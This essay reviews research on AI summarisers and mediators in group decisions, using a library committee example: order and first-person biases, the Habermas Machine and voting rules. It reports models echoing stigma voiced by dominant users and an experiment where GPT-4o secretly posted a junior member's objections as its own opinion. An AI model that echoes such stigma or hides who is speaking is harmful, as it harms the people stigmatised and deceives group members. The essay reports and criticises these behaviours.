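Length by itself seems to matter less than repetition or order. When Xu and colleagues prompted some AI agents to be extraverted, the agents wrote longer justifications but did not consistently gain influence. However, these agents were debating questions with a correct answer. Someone who summarises a meeting also has to decide how much space each view deserves. The easiest guide is how much of the transcript it took up, which would give the chair 45% of the summary.

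### Speaking first and being read last

The same experiment by Xu and colleagues gives the clearest evidence on the effect of speaking order. Three AI agents, two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model, took turns for four rounds and settled each question by majority vote. The stronger agent spoke either before or after the other two. The researchers repeated this with ten pairs of models on about 800 questions. When the stronger agent and the weaker pair started with different answers and the group adopted one of them, it chose the stronger agent's answer 79.8% of the time if that agent had spoken first and 58.8% if it had spoken last. The groups' accuracy also fell slightly, from 68.8% to 66.4%.

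Early topics also last longer in group chats between AI agents than in human chats. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found this by tracking keywords that first appeared in the opening seven turns. For keywords from the first turn, the effect was weaker in two reasoning models than in the other models.

But Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Zhang and colleagues collected agents' views separately, showed them to a model in different orders, and found that the views near the end carried more weight. The two results are consistent if speaking first helps because everybody responds to the first speaker, and being read last helps because the text is closest to where the model starts writing. A chair who opens the discussion and then sums it up gets both advantages. The results also mean that no position in the AI's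 input is neutral, so moving the chair's comments from the top to the bottom wouldn't be a safe correction.

### "I believe" and "the chair believes"

Members usually state their opinions in the first person, and models often agree with opinions stated that way, even wrong ones. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked seven models of roughly seven billion parameters multiple-choice questions. They preceded each question with a line such as "I believe the right answer is B", and the suggested answer was always wrong. On average, the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time.

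Some of the supposed users also stated their level of expertise, from beginner to professor, but this changed agreement by at most 4.4% in any model. Grammatical person mattered more. Agreement was on average 13.6% higher when a user stated a belief in the first person than when the prompt attributed the same belief to someone else. Wang and colleagues then examined the internal computations of two of the models and found largely overlapping patterns for beginners, intermediates and experts, but clearly different ones for first-person and third-person statements.

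Other experiments, however, suggest that the chair's title can matter. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave pairs of AI agents unequal jobs, such as school principal and teacher, and had one try to persuade the other. All six models showed some authority bias, in which the higher-status agent persuaded more often, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points. With GPT-5, for example, the success rate rose from 15.7% to 18.2%. A model judged whether each attempt succeeded, and its verdicts matched those of human annotators in 83% of cases.

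The two findings can be reconciled, because a quiz-taker who claims to be a professor has no power over the model that answers, whereas a principal outranks a teacher within the conversation. Presentation seems to matter as well. In Hu and Qu's tests, lines attributed to a panel of experts overturned more answers than lines without a speaker, by 12.9 points, but most of that difference came from presenting the lines as a panel's view and little from the word "expert". With the answer options hidden, the panel's advantage shrank to 2.1 points. In tests by Yang and colleagues, one model still favoured senior job titles when its instructions put junior staff in charge.

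All of these effects are small compared with the effect of stating an opinion. Removing the word "chair" from the AI's input is easy and worth doing, but it does not address that larger effect.

### When the loudest members set the tone

Dominant members also supply the words used to describe everyone else's position. *SDARE-Bench* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a harmful version of this. It contains 1,138 single-user messages and 1,388 written dialogues between four people, each ending with a request for help. Most include stigma, the treatment of someone's condition or circumstances as a reason to think less of them. The language is polite enough to pass five filters for harmful content.

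Eight models wrote replies, and a classifier trained on experts' judgements found stigma in 31% of those to single users and 69% of those to groups. Models pushed back against the stigma in 14.6% of replies to single users and 4.8% of replies to groups. The group dialogues were also longer and more complicated, and Fong and colleagues say their design doesn't isolate the effect of the number of speakers.

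A second comparison by Fong and colleagues bears more directly on dominance. In their ordinary dialogues with stigma, one person voiced it, another backed it up, a third was its target, and the fourth defended the target. They also wrote dialogues with no target or defender, where three people backed up the first. The share of replies with stigma was 79.9% in the ordinary dialogues and 97.5% in these. With a single user, it was 69.0% when that user had voiced the stigma and 12.8% when the user was its target.

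The library committee could face a mild form of this. Suppose the chair and two others keep mentioning that homeless people spend their days at the branch and that this "puts families off", and nobody in the chat speaks for the homeless people. If the chair then asks the AI to write the case for a closure, the AI may also describe them as a nuisance, and that view would appear in a committee document as if all seven members shared it.

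### A procedure for equalising the input

If the most talkative member contributes 900 words, an AI told to "treat all members equally" still reads all of them. It seems safer to change what the AI reads before it drafts anything. This requires two separate sessions. In the first, the AI reads the transcript and prepares the material. In the second, it writes the summary from that material without seeing the transcript.

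1. Store each member's contributions separately, under a code that the software assigns. Set aside remarks about procedure, which the chair makes as part of the job.
2. List every point once, however often members made it. Next to it, record how many members made it and what they based it on.
3. Restate each point in the third person, including how sure the member is. Give every member the same number of words for their overall position.
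4. Replace names and titles with neutral labels such as "Member 4". Don't drop the label altogether.
5. Have the second session draft the summary several times, with the members in a different order each time and the same standing request. Then compare the drafts.
6. Put names or qualifications back where a point depends on someone's expertise, and let every member check their own entries.

In the library committee's chat, the first step removes 200 words the chair used to open the discussion and call on people to speak. That leaves the chair with 700 of 1,800 words, or 39%, so chairing the meeting doesn't fully explain the imbalance.

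The second step does more. The chair's 700 words contain 14 statements but only four different points:

| Point | Times the chair made it | Members who made it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| After next year, closing a branch saves more than shorter hours | 6 | 3 | The committee's table of facts |
| Residents would oppose a levy | 5 | 1 | Experience on other boards, no survey |
| The branch building needs repairs | 2 | 1 | A visit last spring |
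| Staff could move to other branches | 1 | 2 | Nobody has checked |
| Leaving the lease early would cost $45,000 | 0 | 1 | The lease |

The other members add 12 points of their own, including the one in the last row, so the full list has 16. The chair contributed to four of them, or 25%. That is still more than 14%, as it should be, because the aim is to stop repetition from counting, and a member who makes more distinct points should get more rows. The lease penalty, which took up 2% of the transcript, now has the same space as the point the chair made six times.

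The basis column prevents another kind of double counting. Three members made the first point, but they all took it from the same table. The AI can report both facts as long as it doesn't present the three members as independent confirmation.

For the third step, suppose the chair wrote, "I've sat on library boards for twenty years, and I can tell you residents will never accept a levy." The AI might restate this as "Member 4 is sure that residents would oppose a levy, based on long experience of library boards." It should not simplify the statement further. "Residents will oppose a levy" would turn one person's forecast into a bare assertion, and bare assertions swayed Hu and Qu's models more than labelled statements did. "Member 4 has some concerns about a levy" would weaken what the chair said. Loaded descriptions need the same care. The AI should restate "puts families off" as "Member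 4 thinks some families avoid the branch because homeless people use it", which the others can question.

The seven statements of overall position get 50 words each, so the chair has 50 of 350 words, or 14%. Members who wrote little can add to their statements, and most of them will already have given some answer to the AI's written questions before the meeting. The limit makes the chair choose what matters most, which may be annoying but tends to make the argument clearer.

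The labels in the fourth step are meant to hide members' roles only from the drafting model, since in a group of seven everybody will recognise the chair's views. The software should assign the numbers at random, because a model might infer that Member 1 is in charge. It should also remove phrases that reveal a member's role, such as "when I spoke to the council leader", and keep them for the sixth step.

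Seven drafts are convenient for the fifth step because each of the seven members can come first once and last once. The software shuffles the members once, then moves the first member to the end after each draft. If it reshuffled them for every draft, any given member would have a 34% chance of never coming first. The clerk, or a simple program, records which of the 16 points appear in each draft. Suppose the lease penalty appears in four drafts, all of them with its author near the beginning or end of the order. Its absence from the other three is then probably due more to order than to importance, so the clerk adds it to the final version.

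The request for the summary should come from the committee's standing instructions. If the chair types the request, the AI gets a first-person message from the most dominant member just before it starts to write.

### What supports each step

The sequence as a whole is an untested proposal. The experiments mostly measured the influences the steps are meant to remove, and only some experiments come close to testing a step.

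| Step | Closest evidence | Did it try the step itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Listing repeated points once | One repeated claim had as much effect as six speakers (Hu and Qu) | No |
| Third person | Models agreed less with reported beliefs than with first-person ones (Wang and colleagues) | Yes, on single quiz questions |
| Removing titles | Agents with higher status persuaded slightly more often (Vijjini and colleagues) | In part, with AI agents |
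| Keeping a neutral label | "Person 1" swayed models less than no label, though not in every model (Hu and Qu) | In part, on single questions |
| Drafting in several orders | Speaking first gave AI agents more influence (Xu and colleagues) | No, it compared orders without combining drafts |

Storing contributions by member needs little evidence, because the other steps can't work without it. The restating is more worrying, because the model that does it has read the whole transcript, including all 900 of the chair's words, and could word the chair's points more precisely than anyone else's. Members can catch some of this when they check their own entries, and the committee can test the whole procedure by swapping the names in a transcript to see whether the summary changes.

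Even if every step worked, the procedure would equalise only what the AI reads. The members will still have heard the chair's 900 words, and the research on people suggests that they will give those words extra weight when they vote. The summary helps most if it arrives while members still have time to talk. It would also help if the chair gave an opinion last, after the others had written theirs. The chair would then have the final word, so should probably not sum up the discussion as well.

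### Does this throw away expertise?

One objection is that some members deserve more weight because they know more. If the chair has spent twenty years on library boards, labeling the chair "Member 4" seems to discard the most valuable information in the transcript. The debates between AI agents give this objection some support, since groups were 2.3 points more accurate when the stronger model spoke first and had more influence. A rule that evened out influence on factual questions could therefore slightly reduce accuracy.

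Giving the stronger agent more influence improved accuracy only up to a point. Xu and colleagues prompted it to be less agreeable, so that it kept its position when it spoke last. Its side then prevailed in 68.4% of disagreements, and accuracy rose to 68.1%. When they also prompted the weaker agents to be more agreeable, the stronger agent prevailed in 71.4% of disagreements, but accuracy fell to 67.2%. The weaker agents evidently had something to contribute. Without these prompts, the three agents together were right more often than the stronger agent alone, which scored 62.3%, even though the weaker models scored only 41.3% by themselves.

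How much someone talks is a poor guide to their expertise. *Strength in Numbers*, a study of women's influence in mixed groups, found that when a woman was the only one in her group, her competence at the task didn't earn her more influence. She also gained less from taking part in discussions than anyone else did. There was modest evidence that these women built up some general influence over the months, but a committee that meets once to settle a budget doesn't have that time. An AI that gives more weight to whoever dominated the transcript would miss some of the expertise that the objection is meant to protect.

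The sixth step therefore brings expertise back for each point separately. The AI's summary might say that the $45,000 penalty figure comes from a member who has managed commercial leases and has read this one, so the others can judge how far to rely on it. The summary should mention the chair's experience alongside the forecast about residents, and add that nobody has done a survey, but it should leave that experience out when reporting the chair's view that a closure is fairer than a levy. Twenty years on library boards may make someone better at predicting what residents will put up with, but it doesn't make their idea of fairness count for more than anybody else's.

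If the chair's forecast comes partly from a private conversation with the council leader, mentioning that conversation gives the group evidence but also reminds them of the chair's connections. The AI should include it if the chair agrees, and name the chair as the source.

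## Supporting a junior member who disagrees

In the library committee, four members prefer a levy to closing a branch and three prefer the closure. Suppose one of the four is the junior member, a part-time librarian who represents the staff, and the chair will soon have a say in whether to renew the librarian's contract. If the junior member now tells the meeting that a closure would be better than a levy, the closure beats the levy 4–3. The closure, which is the chair's first choice, already beats shorter hours 5–2, so it now beats both alternatives and the cycle disappears. The other members can't see that the chair hasn't persuaded anyone.

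*Compliance* means going along with others in public while still disagreeing in private, whereas *conversion* means a change of belief. The psychologist Herbert Kelman argued in 1958 that people comply to gain a reward or avoid a punishment. *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) uses the distinction between compliance and conversion to study how groups of AI agents influence people. A group that mistakes compliance for conversion will think its arguments were better than they were.

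Equal speaking turns help members who can't get a word in, but they don't protect members from what may happen after they speak. A junior member who is afraid of losing their contract will probably use a guaranteed turn to agree with the chair, and would then have to retract a public statement to disagree later.

### Three seniors and one junior

In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested two ways an AI might help a junior member who disagrees. They recruited 96 people in Korea, formed 24 groups of four, and randomly assigned three members of each group to be "seniors" and one to be the "junior". The groups discussed by text chat, and every message showed the writer's rank.

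The tasks were to promote one of several employees to team leader and to pick a contractor. Each had a safe option, a bold option and an unattractive one in between. Seniors were told to protect the company's long-term stability and juniors to prove their worth with a bold choice, so the junior usually started out alone in their preference. At the end, the seniors decided whether the junior deserved a bonus. Juniors believed their pay depended on this decision, but everyone received the same amount.

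Each group did one task with an AI and one without, in varying order. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, spoke every eight turns. In half of the groups, it summarised the majority's view and questioned it with its own arguments. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own opinion. Only the junior knew about this relay. Lee and colleagues mixed the relayed messages with the AI's own so that seniors couldn't tell whether an objection came from a person. They expected the relay to make juniors feel safer.

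These are the juniors' averages. The ratings run from 1 to 7.

| | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | Counterarguments and relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable expressing opinions | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Felt they had influenced the result | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Satisfied with the decision | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |
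| Messages sent | 15.0 | 13.5 | 15.2 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The first row shows psychological safety, meaning how safe people feel to speak up. It fell by 1.4 points with the relay in Lee and colleagues' statistical model, which allows for differences between individuals. When the AI only offered its own counterarguments, juniors became more satisfied and less marginalised, but their psychological safety didn't change. Seniors' comfort stayed between 5.8 and 6.2 throughout.

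Lee and colleagues say the relay increased juniors' participation, but their evidence is thin. Juniors typed more characters but did not send more messages, and the difference in characters was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

In the groups without an AI, juniors sent 15.0 messages on average and seniors 14.9, but seniors rated their own influence at 5.6 and juniors rated theirs at 3.5. Counting turns would have missed this gap. Fear may not explain all of it, since the juniors were also outnumbered three to one.

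Neither kind of AI made the juniors much more likely to win. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports that 80% of decisions across all conditions matched what the seniors preferred. This makes it harder to interpret the rise in satisfaction when the AI made its own counterarguments. The juniors may have felt that the group had considered their view properly before rejecting it, which would be a real improvement, or the AI may just have made losing more pleasant.

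Each AI condition had only about a dozen juniors, and each rating comes from a single survey question. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) also reports that AI counterarguments improved satisfaction, but its 12 groups probably come from the same 24, so it isn't an independent replication.

### Why the relay made juniors feel less safe

In interviews, the juniors said they had expected the AI to get their opinion a better hearing, but they watched the seniors brush it aside. One found this "a little" intimidating. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Some seniors had also noticed that the AI's position shifted with the group's, which made it seem to disagree for the sake of disagreeing.

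People usually soften their reaction to a colleague's idea because the colleague is there. The seniors had no reason to be polite to software, so the juniors may have seen a blunter response to their opinion than if they had voiced it themselves. The juniors also couldn't defend the idea without revealing whose it was. But they lost nothing when the seniors ignored an argument the AI had come up with itself.

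The relay was also awkward to use. Juniors had to follow the group chat, decide what to tell the AI and then wait up to eight turns for it to speak, and the conversation might have moved on by then. One complained that the AI had made the idea sound too formal. The instructions told the model to present each point gently or turn it into a question, so a firm objection could easily come out as a mild suggestion. Another participant wondered who would be responsible if something the AI said changed the decision.

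Some of this is fixable. Lee and colleagues suggest letting the sender edit the text and choose when it appears. A current model would also paraphrase better than GPT-4o did. But better wording may not help much if people ignore a message because an AI seems to have written it. The experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of anonymity, because no group received an anonymous message knowing that a member had written it.

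### Assigned and sincere dissent

Groups have long tried to protect dissenters by assigning someone else to disagree. A *devil's advocate* argues against the prevailing view at the group's request, so nobody should hold the argument against them. Research by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth has shown that this works less well than it should.

In one of her experiments, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant discussed through a computer how much compensation someone should get. The other people's arguments were preprogrammed. Two of these people favoured a low sum, as the participant did, and in some groups a third argued for a high one. Participants were told either that the third person believed this or that the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. The third person's arguments were identical either way. When participants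 later listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their original view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate is more effective when the group knows what the advocate really thinks. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion was unknown. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than all three. Even the advocate who believed the argument did worse, so assigning the role seems to weaken the dissent.

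In a 2002 study by Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 201 employees and managers worked in groups of three. Groups whose members really disagreed searched for information in a less one-sided way than groups with only a devil's advocate. In the later hidden-profile experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, real disagreement helped even when nobody's initial preference was correct, and one dissenter helped as much as three people with three different favourites. The library committee could therefore benefit from hearing the junior member's objection even if a levy turns out to be a bad idea.

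This research suggests another possible reason the relay failed. The junior's objection was sincere, but it reached the seniors through a machine whose job was to object, so it looked like a devil's advocate's. *Conviction by Proxy*, an essay on facilitation, argues that anonymous doubts avoid the problem with devil's advocates because somebody really holds them. That is plausible if the group knows a colleague wrote the message, but the seniors in Korea didn't know.

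### Language models as devil's advocates

In the first experiments with a language model as devil's advocate, the model had little success against a human majority. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had 350 people in 120 small groups predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years (*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*). Each group also saw a prediction from a separate AI system deliberately trained on biased data. The devil's advocate, GPT-3.5, argued against either that prediction or the group's initial majority view. It either posted three criticisms at the start or kept replying throughout.

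Only the devil's advocate that kept arguing against the AI system's prediction made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate, and only narrowly. Arguing against the majority had no clear effect. Chiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's arguments weren't convincing enough, or that the criticism hurt the group's confidence. The most accurate groups also rated their own performance lowest, so people may not enjoy arguments that help them. GPT-3.5 also repeated itself, and one group decided to "let the devil dance by its own", leaving it to argue alone.

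GPT-5 took on this role more selectively in the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues. Most participants saw it challenge an early agreement at least once, but its summaries and reminders may have contributed as much to these groups' better decisions.

Each of those groups had three members of equal status. With either a shared or a private AI, they sent almost 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate. Because the members were equals and had a clear standard for the right answer, the increase probably reflects better coordination. If one member had controlled another's pay, it could have reflected compliance.

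Groups brought up 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate when they had a shared AI, 1.9 when each member had a private one, and 1.7 when they had none. Only the difference between a shared AI and no AI was statistically significant. Members rated the shared AI higher, and some of those with private ones disliked not seeing what the AI told the others. Giving people a private channel doesn't seem to be enough to make them more open.

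### Choosing a channel

A committee has to decide whether a junior member can write to the AI privately, whether the AI passes anything on, and what everybody else knows about it. The main combinations are these:

| Design | What the other members know | What happened to juniors in Lee and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The AI raises its own challenges and has no private channel | Everything | More satisfied and less marginalised, but no safer |
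| The AI helps the junior prepare, and the junior speaks | That private help is available | Not tested |
| The AI posts the junior's point as its own | Nothing about the relay | Less safe and less satisfied |
| The AI posts the junior's words as coming from an unnamed member | That the channel exists, but not who used it | Not tested |

The first design is the best default because some evidence supports it and it requires no secrets. But it doesn't bring the junior's actual reasons into the discussion, so the second is a sensible addition. The third did badly in the only experiment that tried it. The fourth might work better because it keeps the message recognisably human, but that is still a guess.

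The strongest argument against a secret relay is that it deceives the majority about who is speaking. Even if an argument is equally good whoever makes it, the seniors lose information, because from a colleague's objection they would also learn that someone who has to live with the decision thinks it is wrong. They also lose the chance to ask that colleague a follow-up question. In the experiment, the seniors ignored a junior whom they would at least have had to answer if they had known the objection was theirs.

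If the AI secretly relays the junior member's objections, it could hurt the junior member too. Others who find out may assume that everything the AI said came from the junior member, including arguments the AI invented.

A relay can protect anonymity without this deception. Voters in a secret ballot don't know who voted for what, but they all know the rule and have agreed to it. An announced relay can work the same way, with every message marked as coming from a member. Lee and colleagues kept theirs secret because an announced channel reveals that somebody in the group disagrees, which almost identifies the dissenter when there are three seniors and one junior. They think a hidden relay might still have value in organisations that punish dissent severely. But there it would probably be safer to take the objection to someone outside the chair's control than to rely on the chair never discovering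 how the software works.

The other objection is that a paraphrase can still identify its author in a committee of seven. Rewording removes someone's style, but the content often still identifies them. If members know each other's rankings, "a levy would be better than a closure" could come from four people, but "a levy is the best option" from only two. If one of those two is the junior member and the other has already supported a levy openly, everyone will suspect the junior member. A point about staff rotas could only come from the librarian. A wrong guess also does harm, because the chair may blame somebody who wrote nothing.

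The committee can reduce this risk by having all seven members answer the same question through the channel and posting the answers together, so that using it doesn't single anyone out. The AI can also suggest leaving out details that only one person would know. But sometimes the message depends on such a detail, and then no paraphrase will protect the person who wrote it. The AI should tell members this before they write anything and never promise that a message will stay anonymous.

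### What the committee can do for its junior member

The library committee's AI may not act on a private request to influence the discussion, so the junior member can't quietly ask it to challenge the closure. But all seven members can agree in advance that before a vote it will question every option, including the closure, the levy and shorter hours. Lee and colleagues offer a useful model for the question to ask about each one: which risk increases if we choose this option, and how will we manage it? They also suggest requiring a short reply from each member so that nobody can ignore the question.

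The committee could add a written exercise in which everyone gives the best reason against the option they have supported. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview with Schlitz, Nemeth describes an investment firm that uses a stricter version. After choosing a stock, the firm has someone spend several days writing about why the choice is wrong. She considers this about as close to authentic dissent as a group can get without a real dissenter. The library committee's chair would have to write something against closing a branch. A junior member who had publicly backed the closure could also criticise it without seeming defiant, because the exercise requires it.

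In a private chat, the AI can help the junior member work out what to say and how much of it to say under their own name. Suppose the junior member wants to say that the staff would rather have a levy than lose a branch. The AI should point out that an anonymous version would still sound as if it came from the staff representative. It might suggest asking the meeting what each option would mean for staff, a question any member could reasonably ask.

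The AI could also suggest that the junior member talk to the other member who ranks the levy first and has no contract at stake. Nemeth says that one person who challenges a majority frees others to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong. If that other member speaks first, the junior member doesn't have to start the argument.

Finally, the committee should rank the options by secret ballot if its rules allow that. If the junior member votes honestly, a levy will again beat a closure 4–3. The closure may still win under the committee's rule for breaking cycles, but the members will know that most of them prefer a levy to a closure.

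With only seven ballots, though, the count can expose someone who said one thing and voted another. If four members have publicly supported the closure but only three vote for it, the chair will wonder who changed sides. The committee should therefore not ask members to state their preferences before the ballot.

None of this removes the junior member's reason to comply, which is that the chair has a say over the contract. The council can remove that reason by giving the decision about the contract to someone else.

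## Writing a statement the group can accept

Whatever the result of the vote, the library committee has to send the council a text, and its wording can restart the argument. A member who voted against closing a branch may sign a recommendation to close it only if the text acknowledges the drawbacks. An AI mediator can propose wording for the recommendation. The best-known such mediator is the *Habermas Machine*, which researchers at Google DeepMind built and named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher whose theory of democracy centres on citizens giving each other reasons.

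### Predicting what each member would accept

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) described the machine's predecessor in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. Groups of four or five people in Britain wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits, and a language model drafted statements that the whole group might endorse. The main novelty was a reward model that took a member's own opinion as input along with the draft, so the same draft could score high for one member and low for another, whereas an ordinary reward model gives a text the same score for every reader.

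The scores then had to become one result for the group. Write uᵢ for member i's predicted agreement and n for the number of members. Bakker and colleagues used a family of formulas from welfare economics:

W = [ (1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α)).

The higher the number α, the more weight the formula gives to the least satisfied members. When α is 0, W is the plain average of the scores, and when α is exactly 1, the geometric mean replaces the formula. As α rises without limit, only the lowest score matters, a rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls. The model wrote 16 drafts, and the group saw the one with the highest W.

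In more than 70% of comparisons, people preferred these statements to ones the same model wrote from a prompt alone. Group members started out on different sides of about half the questions, and in 40.8% of those cases every member agreed at least somewhat with a statement. When Bakker and colleagues secretly left one or two members' opinions out of the drafting, those members agreed with the result 0.47 points less on a seven-point scale, although they rated its quality about as high. The model was evidently using the particular opinions it received rather than just writing something agreeable.

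The choice of α made no reliable difference to either the average rating or the lowest one. Drafts chosen for their high average rating already pleased the strongest dissenters more than the alternatives did, so a fairer formula may have had little left to improve.

### The Habermas Machine step by step

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) replaced the added-up scores with rankings and gave members a chance to criticise the draft. One question takes a group of about five people roughly 15 minutes:

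1. **Private opinions.** Each member spends five minutes writing what they think and why.
2. **Candidate statements.** A language model drafts 16 group statements from the question and the opinions.
3. **Predicted rankings.** A second, smaller model takes one member's opinion at a time and predicts how that member would rank the 16 drafts.
4. **A simulated election.** The software combines the predicted rankings and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several finalists.
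5. **A real election.** The members rank the finalists themselves, and the software counts their rankings by the same method.
6. **Critiques.** Each member privately writes what they think of the winner and how to improve it.
7. **Revision.** The model drafts new statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. After another simulated and another real election, each member chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

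Suppose the library committee's first winning statement is "We recommend closing one branch." A member might object that this leaves next year's budget $20,000 short, and the revised statement might include a small levy to cover the difference.

The members never talk to each other during this process. Human mediators who use *caucus mediation* also meet each side privately before they propose terms.

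### Counting the rankings

The machine counts both real and predicted rankings by the *Schulze method*, which starts with the majority between each pair of candidates. In the library committee, closing a branch (A) beats shorter hours (B) 5–2, B beats a levy (C) 5–2, and C beats A 4–3.

A *path* from one candidate to another is a chain in which each candidate beats the next. Its strength is the size of the smallest majority along the way. One candidate ranks above another if its strongest path to the other is stronger than the strongest path back.

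| Pair | Strongest path one way | Strongest path back |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A → B: 5 | B → C → A: smaller of 5 and 4, so 4 |
| A and C | A → B → C: smaller of 5 and 5, so 5 | C → A: 4 |
| B and C | B → C: 5 | C → A → B: smaller of 4 and 5, so 4 |

Closing a branch (A) wins because it beats both of the other options by 5 to 4. It beats the levy (C) even though four of the seven members prefer the levy, because the two majorities that link A to C through B are larger. The method always picks a candidate that beats every other head to head, so the paths affect the winner only when no such candidate exists.

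The method also satisfies *independence of clones*. Clones are candidates so similar that every voter ranks them next to each other. Adding another clone can't change whether a clone wins or, if none does, which other candidate wins. This matters when a model writes 16 drafts, because several are likely to be near-copies.

Simpler voting methods can choose the less popular draft when the model writes one of the drafts twice. Suppose four members prefer draft X and three prefer draft Y. If the model writes X in two wordings and everyone votes for one favourite, X's supporters may split two and two, and Y wins with three votes. Awarding points for rank has the opposite problem, because it rewards copies. If a draft earns one point for each draft that a member ranks below it, X leads Y by 4 to 3. But if the model adds a copy of Y that everyone ranks just below the original, X gets 8 points and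 Y wins with 10. Under the Schulze method, X beats Y in both cases.

No method has every property a committee might want. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. He proved that if such a rule respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator, the group's ranking of two options must sometimes depend on how members rank a third. The Schulze method has this dependence. If the committee removes shorter hours from its list, the levy beats closing a branch 4–3, although nobody has changed their mind about either.

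The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that the Schulze method is also vulnerable to strategic voting. The two members who rank the options B, C, A could falsely rank the levy (C) first. The levy would then beat both other options 4–3, and they would get their second choice instead of their last.

### Ratings, rankings and exaggeration

Rankings discard information that a committee may care about, namely how strongly members feel. Suppose the AI has written two drafts:

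- **S1** recommends closing the branch and covering the $20,000 shortfall with a small levy. Five members rate it 7 out of 7. The two who rank a closure last rate it 2.
- **S2** says that every option has serious costs and asks the council to weigh them. All seven members rate it 5.

The three obvious ways to choose between them disagree, and they react differently if the two dissenters exaggerate by rating S1 at 1 and S2 at 7:

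| Rule | Honest ratings | After the two exaggerate |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the ratings | S1 wins, 39 to 35 | S2 wins, 39 to 37 |
| Protect the worst-off member | S2 wins, 5 to 2 | S2 wins, 5 to 1 |
| Count who prefers which | S1 wins, 5 members to 2 | S1 wins, 5 members to 2 |

In the formula from Bakker and colleagues, S2 scores higher than S1 when α is above about 0.86. The committee cannot tell from the ratings whether α should be above or below that value.

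The rule of protecting the worst-off member gives anyone willing to overstate their dislike something close to a veto. The table doesn't show this because the two dissenters already get what they want. If one of the five supporters of S1 rates S2 at 1, S2's lowest rating falls below S1's, and S1 wins. The dissenters could respond by rating S1 at 1 as well.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give two reasons for the switch from ratings to rankings. Adding ratings assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's, which is doubtful, and it encourages people to overstate their feelings. Rankings don't entirely solve the problem of overstatement. In the simulated elections, the model infers each member's ranking from what they have written, so someone who calls a closure "a catastrophe" might still affect the predictions. But that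 person can at most move a draft from the top to the bottom of one ranking out of seven.

Other researchers have kept the worst-off rule and applied it while the statement is being written. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, represent each member by a language model that gives a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word. A statement's value to a member is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities, and the software searches for the text whose lowest value across members is as high as possible. It did better on that measure than their baselines, including the Habermas Machine. However, the measure is based on the models standing in for members, so it doesn't directly show whether the members themselves would sign the letter.

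Blair and Larson also propose choosing the statement by lottery, with probabilities that maximise the product of the members' expected utilities. No subgroup could then do better by using only its proportional share of the probability. If the ratings above served as utilities, the lottery would pick S1 about 48% of the time. This resolves the conflict between five members and two elegantly, but few councils would accept a budget recommendation chosen by lottery.

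Ranking is probably the best way for the library committee to choose a draft, with ratings used to flag strong objections. S2 is unobjectionable mainly because it recommends nothing, and choosing the draft with the highest minimum rating will often favor texts like it. But if two members rate the winning draft at 2, the committee should find out why before it sends the letter. Those members may be exaggerating, or they may know something about the closure that the other five haven't understood.

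### What the 2024 experiments found

Tessler and colleagues tested the machine in 2023 on people in Britain, most of whom they recruited online. In one experiment, they formed 75 groups and randomly picked one member of each to act as a mediator and compete with the machine. They trained these mediators and offered them a generous bonus if the group liked their statement best. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

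Outside readers found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. They saw no difference in whether a statement included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly.

The human competition was fairly weak, because the mediators were lay people with only some training. The comparison also left out critiques and revision, so we don't know how well a person would have responded to objections. That is a serious gap, because revision improved the machine's statements considerably. In three other experiments, between 64% and 68% of members preferred the revised statement to the first one. To check whether members simply liked whatever came later, a further experiment compared revisions that used their critiques with revisions that ignored them. Members ranked the revisions that used their critiques higher.

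Opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average. In the first of the three experiments, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read each other's opinions, without a mediator, didn't converge.

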